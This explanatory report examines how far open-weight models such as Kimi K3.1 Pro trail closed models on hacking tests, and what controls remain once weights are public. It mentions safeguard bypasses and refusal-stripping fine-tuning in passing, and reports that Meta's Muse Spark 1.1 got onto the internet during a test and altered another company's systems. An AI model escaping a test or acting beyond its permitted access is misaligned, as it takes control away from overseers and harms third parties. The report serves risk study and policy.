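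On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed explains that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3's average run probably covered less than half of the work. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, once someone gives it a way in.

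They did not convert these results into months, but in other people's figures, K3's lag varies widely with the test. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues tested K3 on programming, web research and other office tasks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). K3 scored higher than Fable 5, which had come out seven weeks before K3's weights, but the team still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work.

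### Has an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The closed models that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched in July were all older than these two. AISI therefore warned that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months didn't show how long open-weight developers would need to match the April jumps.

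The downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, in cyberattack tests about seven months later at most. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two on three new networks with stronger defences. On one of them, Doing Life, every machine ran antivirus software and the network blocked weaker ways of logging in (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which is better. Neither model finished the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful run cost about $42.

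K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". This comparison doesn't include Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 is very likely better at hacking. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57 percent on ExploitBench, and Z.AI lists Mythos 5 at 78 percent. If Mythos 5 is better, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at attacking networks by 4 November, 211 days after Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

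Another open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, may have reached that level earlier, as Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. The evidence is mixed. By Z.AI's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8) but was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack tasks while Mythos 5 completed 247. Its ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent is close to Mythos Preview's 57 percent, but Z.AI and CAISI ran the test separately and may have used different settings.

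Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 lower, using Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. Even counting back six to seven months from 16 October, when Epoch published the estimate, gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from August, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, gives January or February. GLM-5.3 was therefore probably slightly behind Mythos Preview overall, and K3.1 Pro is the more convincing match.

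### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimates alone put the lag at anywhere from three to seven months. Its *Open-weight models* lists them by date, with the shortest lags on its general index and longer ones on hacking and a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate figures for hacking and overall ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research estimate based on 291 hacking tasks.

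| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Ergo | 6 months at release |
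| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | Leading models | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | Leading models | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | Leading models | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
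| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Leading models | About 7 months |

Open-weight models are ahead of closed ones in some subjects and behind in others. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93 percent to 92, but solved only 40 percent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5. Epoch AI also finds a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, but CAISI found a shorter one for GLM-5.2.

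There is much less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be "only a few months" behind leading closed models on biology as well as hacking. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and it warns against applying them to other fields.

Even within a subject, the measured gap between downloadable and closed models can depend on the test, as CAISI's percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and two closed models show.

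| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private software translation) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (public attack-building) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

All three models answer nine in ten of the science questions correctly, so those questions show no lag for GLM-5.2 but can hardly distinguish the models. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 passed about half as many checks as Mythos Preview. PortBench is private, so developers can't train on its questions or on close imitations of them, which may explain part of the difference. But GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, so the gap is bigger on hard tests whether or not they are private.

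To combine tests like these into one lag, CAISI gives each model a single score, based on how hard the tasks it solved were. On this scale, 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds of success = 10^((model's score − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it ten times out of eleven if it scored 400 points higher. CAISI then looks for the closed model with the nearest score. K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so it's much less certain than the others. If CAISI had used only science questions, K3 would probably have looked much closer to the frontier.

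Some tests put open-weight models at a disadvantage. People who run private tests often avoid the Chinese developers' own services so as not to reveal the questions, and the other hosts they use sometimes run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2, running it on rented machines and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.AI's published scores. *How far behind are open models* also notes that OpenAI had access to one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised closed models' scores. Its estimate of an 8 to 10 month gap may therefore be too high.

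The measured gap between models can also depend on how much text they may generate. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it was limited to two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it was limited to ten million. A low limit could therefore hide much of the difference between two models if one makes better use of extra tokens.

Estimates also differ on whether the lag is shrinking or growing, partly because they start from different models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on an Artificial Analysis index fell from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. DeepSeek released R1 only a month after V3, but starting a comparison with R1 instead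 of V3 is likely to show open-weight models falling behind rather than catching up.

Cloutier and colleagues expect the lag to grow and shrink in cycles. A closed developer pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done, partly through distillation. They calculate that the time open-weight developers need to catch up has halved with each cycle, but they count only three cycles and chose different tests for each. On their tests, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the model that began the reasoning cycle, because the first R1 fell short and only an updated version in May 2025 caught up. On other tests, DeepSeek took 4.3 months to match o1-preview.

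### What the lag leaves out

Release dates don't show when a developer first had a working model. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, K3.1 Pro's weights came out more than eight months after Anthropic had a model of that class. Closed developers may be using even stronger models privately today. Outsiders can't include these in a comparison, so the true lead is longer than any published lag.

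A steady lag can also hide a growing difference in ability. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which happens to equal its estimate of the open-weight lag. If progress is steady, the difference in task length is:

closed model's task length ÷ open-weight model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

When the lag and the doubling time are both 5.7 months, the closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the downloadable model can. Lyptus found a slower pace for the whole period since 2019, with task length doubling every 9.8 months. At that pace, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.5 times as long. The leading closed models may therefore still be pulling further ahead in task length, even though AISI reports that the gap has held at roughly the same number of months.

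The lag also depends on a few developers continuing to publish. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.AI at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Z.AI had published the weights by October. Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to weaken its hacking ability by removing security-related material from two stages of training, as Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes. On Moonshot's internal test of building attacks, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of tasks and the published version solved 81 percent. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro's hacking ability was still behind that of closed models that had been public for at least three months.

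The lag depends partly on these company decisions. If the Chinese developers had kept all their models closed this year, Ergo might now be the best open-weight model, and Raschka's figure for 3 December would be up to 177 days instead of 93. A government that plans around a three-month lag assumes that Moonshot and its competitors will keep publishing weights as they do now. If they stop, defenders get more time, but people who rely on open weights for private or independent work lose access to newer models.

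### When is the lag a fair measure of preparation time?

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, but how much of it a particular defender gets depends on when that defender could start:

preparation time = date attackers can use the ability freely − date the defender could start preparing

The roughly 40 companies with early access to Mythos Preview had up to seven months before an open-weight model matched it, if K3.1 Pro was the first to do so. A hospital that had no access to a comparable model until the summer, or didn't hear the warnings, had less time. The release lag is a fair estimate of the time available to defenders who can use a new closed model as soon as it is released and have staff ready to act on what it finds.

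Attackers don't always have to wait for open weights. Some trick closed models into helping them, and a private chat group was using Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. The lag is a better guide to when to expect large, sustained attacks, because a company hosting a model may notice those and close the account.

An average lag across many tasks can be misleading when attackers need only one ability, which a downloadable model may already give them. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, yet Epoch AI used it to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. For that kind of attack, the relevant delay is how long Firefox users wait for an update.

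## What can still be controlled once weights are public?

On 12 June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer, but no such letter could shut down the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Before publication, a developer can limit what the model is able to do or keep the weights private. After publication, governments and developers can only make the model harder to find or run.

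### How the June order ended

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

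American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes the letter as a licence requirement under which Anthropic needed permission before giving any foreign person access. The order therefore treated using a hosted model as an export, even though no weights left Anthropic's servers.

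The government relaxed the order in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised to let government testers examine its most capable future models before release.

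Anthropic also found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration attack, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, concludes that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That is a fair conclusion about the abilities in the Amazon report, which concerned a few simple flaws. But Mythos 5 could do much more, and AISI did not find an open-weight model that performed comparably until K3.1 Pro. For 18 days, the order therefore kept a rare ability from most people, including the defenders who had been using it.

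The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Both requests could work because each company held the only authorised copies of its model.

### Testing for the worst case

The developer of a closed model can test it with its safeguards on, since customers will use it that way. Such a test gives little assurance about a model whose weights are about to become public, because people who have the weights can remove trained-in refusals.

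Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers did this through fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the fine-tuned versions with other companies' models and with o3, OpenAI's own closed model.

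The hostile versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. Gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities already available from other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's case for publishing therefore relied heavily on where it had set its threshold for dangerous capability and on what other companies had already released.

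People in the field call this kind of comparison marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk with what people can already get

Judging a release by the risk it adds to existing models makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model does little if everyone has an equally good one. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each made some kind of attack 10 percent more likely to succeed, every one might look acceptable, yet the chance of success would have grown 2.6-fold (1.1^10). Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to review the cumulative change periodically.

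A test also shows only what the testers could get the model to do with the methods they had. The gpt-oss weights will still be available when people have better fine-tuning methods and better tools to connect to the model. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. That is a reason to leave a wide safety margin before publishing, but testing is still useful because it can stop a plainly dangerous release.

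Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test a model with hostile fine-tuning before releasing its weights openly, and they want outside auditors to have full access to the weights. A model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far behind them would need only a simple evaluation. Most people who publish models on Hugging Face would need only the simple evaluation, because their models are far behind the frontier.

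### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make a model that has little dangerous knowledge to recover. The simplest way is to remove documents on chosen subjects from the training data. Someone who wants the missing skill then has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable data and expertise. Tse and colleagues call this filtering one of the most durable defences available. In the studies they cite, filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

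Casper and colleagues report more mixed evidence on filtering training data. They cite 2025 experiments by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model, but it removed many harmless documents. These models had about 7 billion parameters, roughly a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, so the result may not hold for the largest models. OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, but it was ineffective. Such differences are hard to explain because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

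Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. It is less effective at removing knowledge of a niche topic or changing general tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders study much the same material. When Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training data, the model's ability to build attacks fell only modestly. A stricter filter might have done more, but would probably also have made the model worse at finding and fixing flaws.

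A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it online. Filtering therefore protects most against beginners, who may not know which documents to look for, and less against a state laboratory, which can supply its own.

A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing it may mean starting again. A company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training has a strong incentive to publish the model anyway.

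Modular training could reduce that problem. The developer trains the model so that what it learns about a chosen subject is stored in a separate block of weights, then leaves that block out of the published file. A single training run produces both the public version and the complete model, which the developer can reserve for its own use or for, say, vetted biologists. Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown this only at small scale.

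Researchers have done early work on encrypting weights so that a model runs only on chips holding an authorised key. Nobody has demonstrated this at frontier scale. If it worked, the key holder would regain some control over each copy, but users would lose the independence that attracts many of them to open weights.

### Who can still be stopped after release?

Five kinds of control remain after publication.

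| Control | Whom it binds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Companies with money and a reputation to lose | Criminals, foreign armed forces, users of relabelled copies |
| Removal by hosting sites | New users who look in the usual places | Existing holders, torrent users, sites abroad |
| Duties on commercial hosts | Customers who buy answers from a regulated host | Anyone who runs a private copy |
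| Duties on cloud providers | Customers who rent accelerators from a regulated company | Owners of hardware, customers of foreign clouds |
| Controls on chip exports | Chipmakers and large foreign buyers | Anyone who needs only a few servers |

Licences depend on the publisher to enforce them. A publisher may well sue a large company that owes it fees, but it has less reason to spend money pursuing a stranger who misuses a model. People who re-upload altered models often drop the licence terms, so later users may never see them.

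Hosting sites have more practical power. Hugging Face could check who is downloading a dangerous model, or remove versions that have had their safeguards stripped out. Tse and colleagues see such sites, and the companies that deploy models, as the main places where access can still be controlled. But one of the sites they name, ModelScope, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, which has no duty to obey an American order to remove a file it hosts in China.

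In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a ban on dangerous models would still be worthwhile because it would reach Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only honest users. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that governments also ban copyright infringement and child pornography without expecting to eliminate them.

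The comparison with guns is weak, because seizing a gun takes it out of circulation, while deleting one copy of a file leaves the others. The other two comparisons are better. A ban would drive a model out of ordinary business, and fewer people would come across it. The ban would also be easier to enforce against a model like K3, which needs a server with eight data-centre accelerators, than against one that runs on a gaming card. But honest users would lose the model immediately, and determined attackers would have the strongest reason to look for it elsewhere.

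A commercial host handles every request to the model, so a duty to monitor for misuse suits it. A cloud provider that rents out the server usually knows who a customer is and how much hardware they use, but not what they ask the model, so it is better placed to check identities.

In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department never put the rule into effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The identity checks could have helped investigators trace an attack to a rented server. The reporting duty wouldn't have covered someone who only ran K3, because it applied only to training.

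American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes how Chinese companies that can't buy restricted chips can use them through cloud services. It discusses two bills in Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would restrict such use, and the other would give the Commerce Department power over exports of AI systems themselves. Limits on remote access would most affect companies that need thousands of accelerators to train a model. A person who rents eight for a day, perhaps through a company registered elsewhere, would be much harder to notice.

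### What chip controls can do

Controls on chips are similarly weak at preventing people from running a published model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Suppose a company wants 100,000 accelerators to train a frontier model and the controls stop 99.9 percent of them. The remaining 100 are far too few for the training run but enough for twelve servers running K3.

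Chip controls therefore mainly affect the supply of future models. They can make it slower and more expensive for a Chinese developer to train the next model like K3, and they limit how many copies of K3 a Chinese company can run at once. They do very little to stop a small group that has already downloaded K3 from using it.

In August 2026 Just Security published an argument that the strategy of controlling such chokepoints is "designed for a world that no longer exists", citing China's advances in open-weight AI. The controls haven't kept Chinese developers from training strong models, but that doesn't show what those developers would have achieved with unlimited chips. Anthropic spends far more on computing than MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and the best Chinese models still trail the best closed models. A government can also relax the controls for commercial reasons. In December 2025 the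 Trump administration said it would let NVIDIA sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### How export law treats weights

The United States first tried to control exports of weights as such in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and a common estimate of the number used in training is:

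operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the same formula it would reach the threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Llama 3.1. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of computation, but it shows how a threshold based on computation could miss a very capable model with an efficient design.

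The threshold did not apply to open-weight models, which the rule excluded altogether, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes. The department judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. Each stronger open release, from any country, would therefore have exempted more closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

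History also gives reason to doubt that export law can contain a file. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. In the best-known case, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, but not of printed books. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages back into a working program. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

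Encryption also led American courts to consider whether computer code is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. If weights are speech, a law requiring permission to publish them would be hard to defend in court. Vagle (2026), *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The case for treating weights as speech seems weaker than the case for code, because programmers read code to learn from one another and nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers. But a judge could see publishing a model as a way of sharing research.

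Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they target stages that a few companies control. Chipmaking and large-scale cloud computing fit that description better than downloading weights does. The evidence on both suggests that export controls could limit large-scale training and use, but would do much less to limit what someone can do on a single server.

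China's proposed export controls would also exempt published models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

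If that last provision applies to new releases, a developer such as Moonshot might need a licence before publishing a restricted model for the first time. The Chinese government could then refuse a licence for the strongest open-weight models before their release, the only time when a refusal could keep them private. The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so it may seldom refuse.

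### Reviews before release

The American government has a review programme for new models, but it hasn't published the rules. In October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) wrote that it was still unclear which models the programme covers. MacCarthy reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models, after a campaign led by NVIDIA and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign aimed to prevent restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for distillation. The programme is officially voluntary, but companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls like those on Anthropic.

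If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, the government is reviewing only the models it could still switch off. In an example MacCarthy gives, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test, because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly, and altered another company's systems. In August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. A fault of this kind would be no less serious in a model with public weights, and Meta couldn't make everyone install a fix.

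Reviewers can test an open-weight model after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would then judge what malicious users could do with the weights, and wouldn't need to rely on refusals. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common argument for exempting open-weight models from review, which is that checking safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them through a company's service.

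MacCarthy wants Congress to require such reviews and ban models that fail them, and argued in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) that Chinese models should face the same tests as any others. Anthropic objected to the June order, complaining that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. A fixed procedure would matter even more for open weights, because once a developer has published them, it is too late for the government to block the release.

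### Tiered release

Several proposals would replace the choice between open and closed with a series of steps. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model because the risk stays acceptable even if someone removes its safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, the developer starts with limited access, such as hosting the model or sharing it with vetted researchers, while deciding whether to release the weights. The developer doesn't release a red-zone model unless a later evaluation changes its classification.

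An open-weight model can fall in a higher zone than a closed model with the same ability, because its developer can't monitor users or cut them off. The zone also depends on how well society can cope with misuse. If companies that make custom DNA started checking every order for dangerous sequences, a biology model that was too risky to publish one year might be acceptable the next.

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, followed this pattern with GLM-5.3, but it still decided for itself whether to publish. Under a voluntary system, the company that judges the risk of a release also gains users from it.

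Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system, in which developers release a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. They also point out that nobody outside a company can verify whether it follows its own safety framework. Meta, for instance, released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its framework. An independent review would help, but the reviewer would need the power to delay a release.

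Between closed and open release, letting approved researchers download the weights is much riskier than giving them hosted access, as Meta learned from the LLaMA leak. A developer who allows such downloads should assume that the weights may soon be public, so the model needs to pass nearly the same tests as one meant for open release.

### Publishers in other countries

Any of these rules would bind only publishers within a government's reach. At the start of December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's general index. An American law that kept Ergo private would have withheld little from an attacker who could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same law could matter much more if an American company were about to publish the world's strongest model, or one with a dangerous skill that the Chinese models lacked.

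MacCarthy suggests requiring foreign developers to pass American safety tests before companies in the United States can use their models. Moonshot could lose revenue if it were excluded, since large hosting companies need a paid agreement to sell access to K3. But a developer that earns little in the United States could ignore the requirement, and the weights would still be available everywhere else.

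That leaves agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. MacCarthy thinks the two could cooperate on narrow technical risks, as their police already do against online scam centres and child pornography networks. But both governments want to stop those criminals, whereas China wants Moonshot and Z.AI to succeed. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach on a few dangers that threaten both countries, such as models helping someone make a pathogen, than on hacking ability in general, which both governments use.

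## Does holding weights back buy useful time?

Withholding a model's weights delays attackers, but it also delays defenders who could have used the same model. Whether the delay is useful depends on who finds a substitute first and what defenders get done in the meantime.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

A political fight over Kimi K3 began before its weights were public. American officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July 2026 a large group of technology companies opposed restrictions in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include NVIDIA, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

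The letter concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities". It also argues that many teams working with open models will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. It adds that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can break into them, they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and each becomes a single point of failure if everyone relies on a handful of them.

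Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic in a post on its website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He rejects a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country.

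The main disagreement is over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against that virus would take years even in the best case. His best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production.

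Neither side offers much evidence. The letter relies on a comparison with open-source software, while Amodei relies on a worry about one field and says testing should settle the question. Testing could settle only part of it, because tests can measure what a model can do but not how long hospitals take to install a patch.

Both sides also have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software for running open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Commey, whose model of release decisions appears below, points out that a closed developer keeps its subscription revenue whether or not withholding makes anyone safer. A developer that publishes weights can gain users and weaken a competitor while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

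Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also opposes a ban, but because the rest of the world would go on using Chinese models, which Hedlin considers less safe. Hedlin proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for safety and performance. That might improve the models most people use. But an attacker can pick the least safe model available, so a safer one would help against attackers only if the others were much less capable.

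### Marginal risk

Any claim that a release is dangerous needs a comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain how to work out marginal risk, the comparison OpenAI made for gpt-oss. They compare an open model with closed models and with older tools such as web search. Someone who wants to show that a model adds risk should work through six steps:

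1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open models add, given those harms and defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. A common gap was failing to check whether the dangerous information a model gave could also be found with a search engine. These gaps mean that the studies hadn't measured the risks, not that the risks were small.

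They judged the added risk considerable in one of their two examples, fake sexual images of real people, and low in the other, finding software flaws. Open image models let someone without skill make pictures of a particular person, and the models run on a phone or laptop, so limiting who has the weights is hardly feasible. For software flaws, attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open ones.

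The second judgement is now out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro can attack a defended test network from start to finish. But Kapoor and colleagues said that it assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Giving defenders a new model first is an attempt to preserve their better access.

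The six steps aren't enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps leave out the benefits of release and any unforeseen dangers. The steps also cover only a single moment, but substitutes keep arriving, so a model that adds a great deal of risk in April may add very little by November.

### How Commey models the delay

Commey adds to the comparison the time each of three groups would need to get an adequate substitute if the developer kept its weights private. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, will put some effort into getting a substitute. Opportunistic attackers will misuse a model if it is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software and networks.

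Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of λS per year, and defenders at a rate of λD. The average wait is one year divided by the rate, so attackers with a rate of 1.5 per year wait an average of eight months. Each rate covers every route, including theft, distillation, buying access through a middleman and waiting for a competitor's release. If the routes are independent, the total rate is the sum of their individual rates.

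Commey then calculates how much access each group gets while the developer withholds the weights, counting access soon as worth more than access later:

discounted access = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

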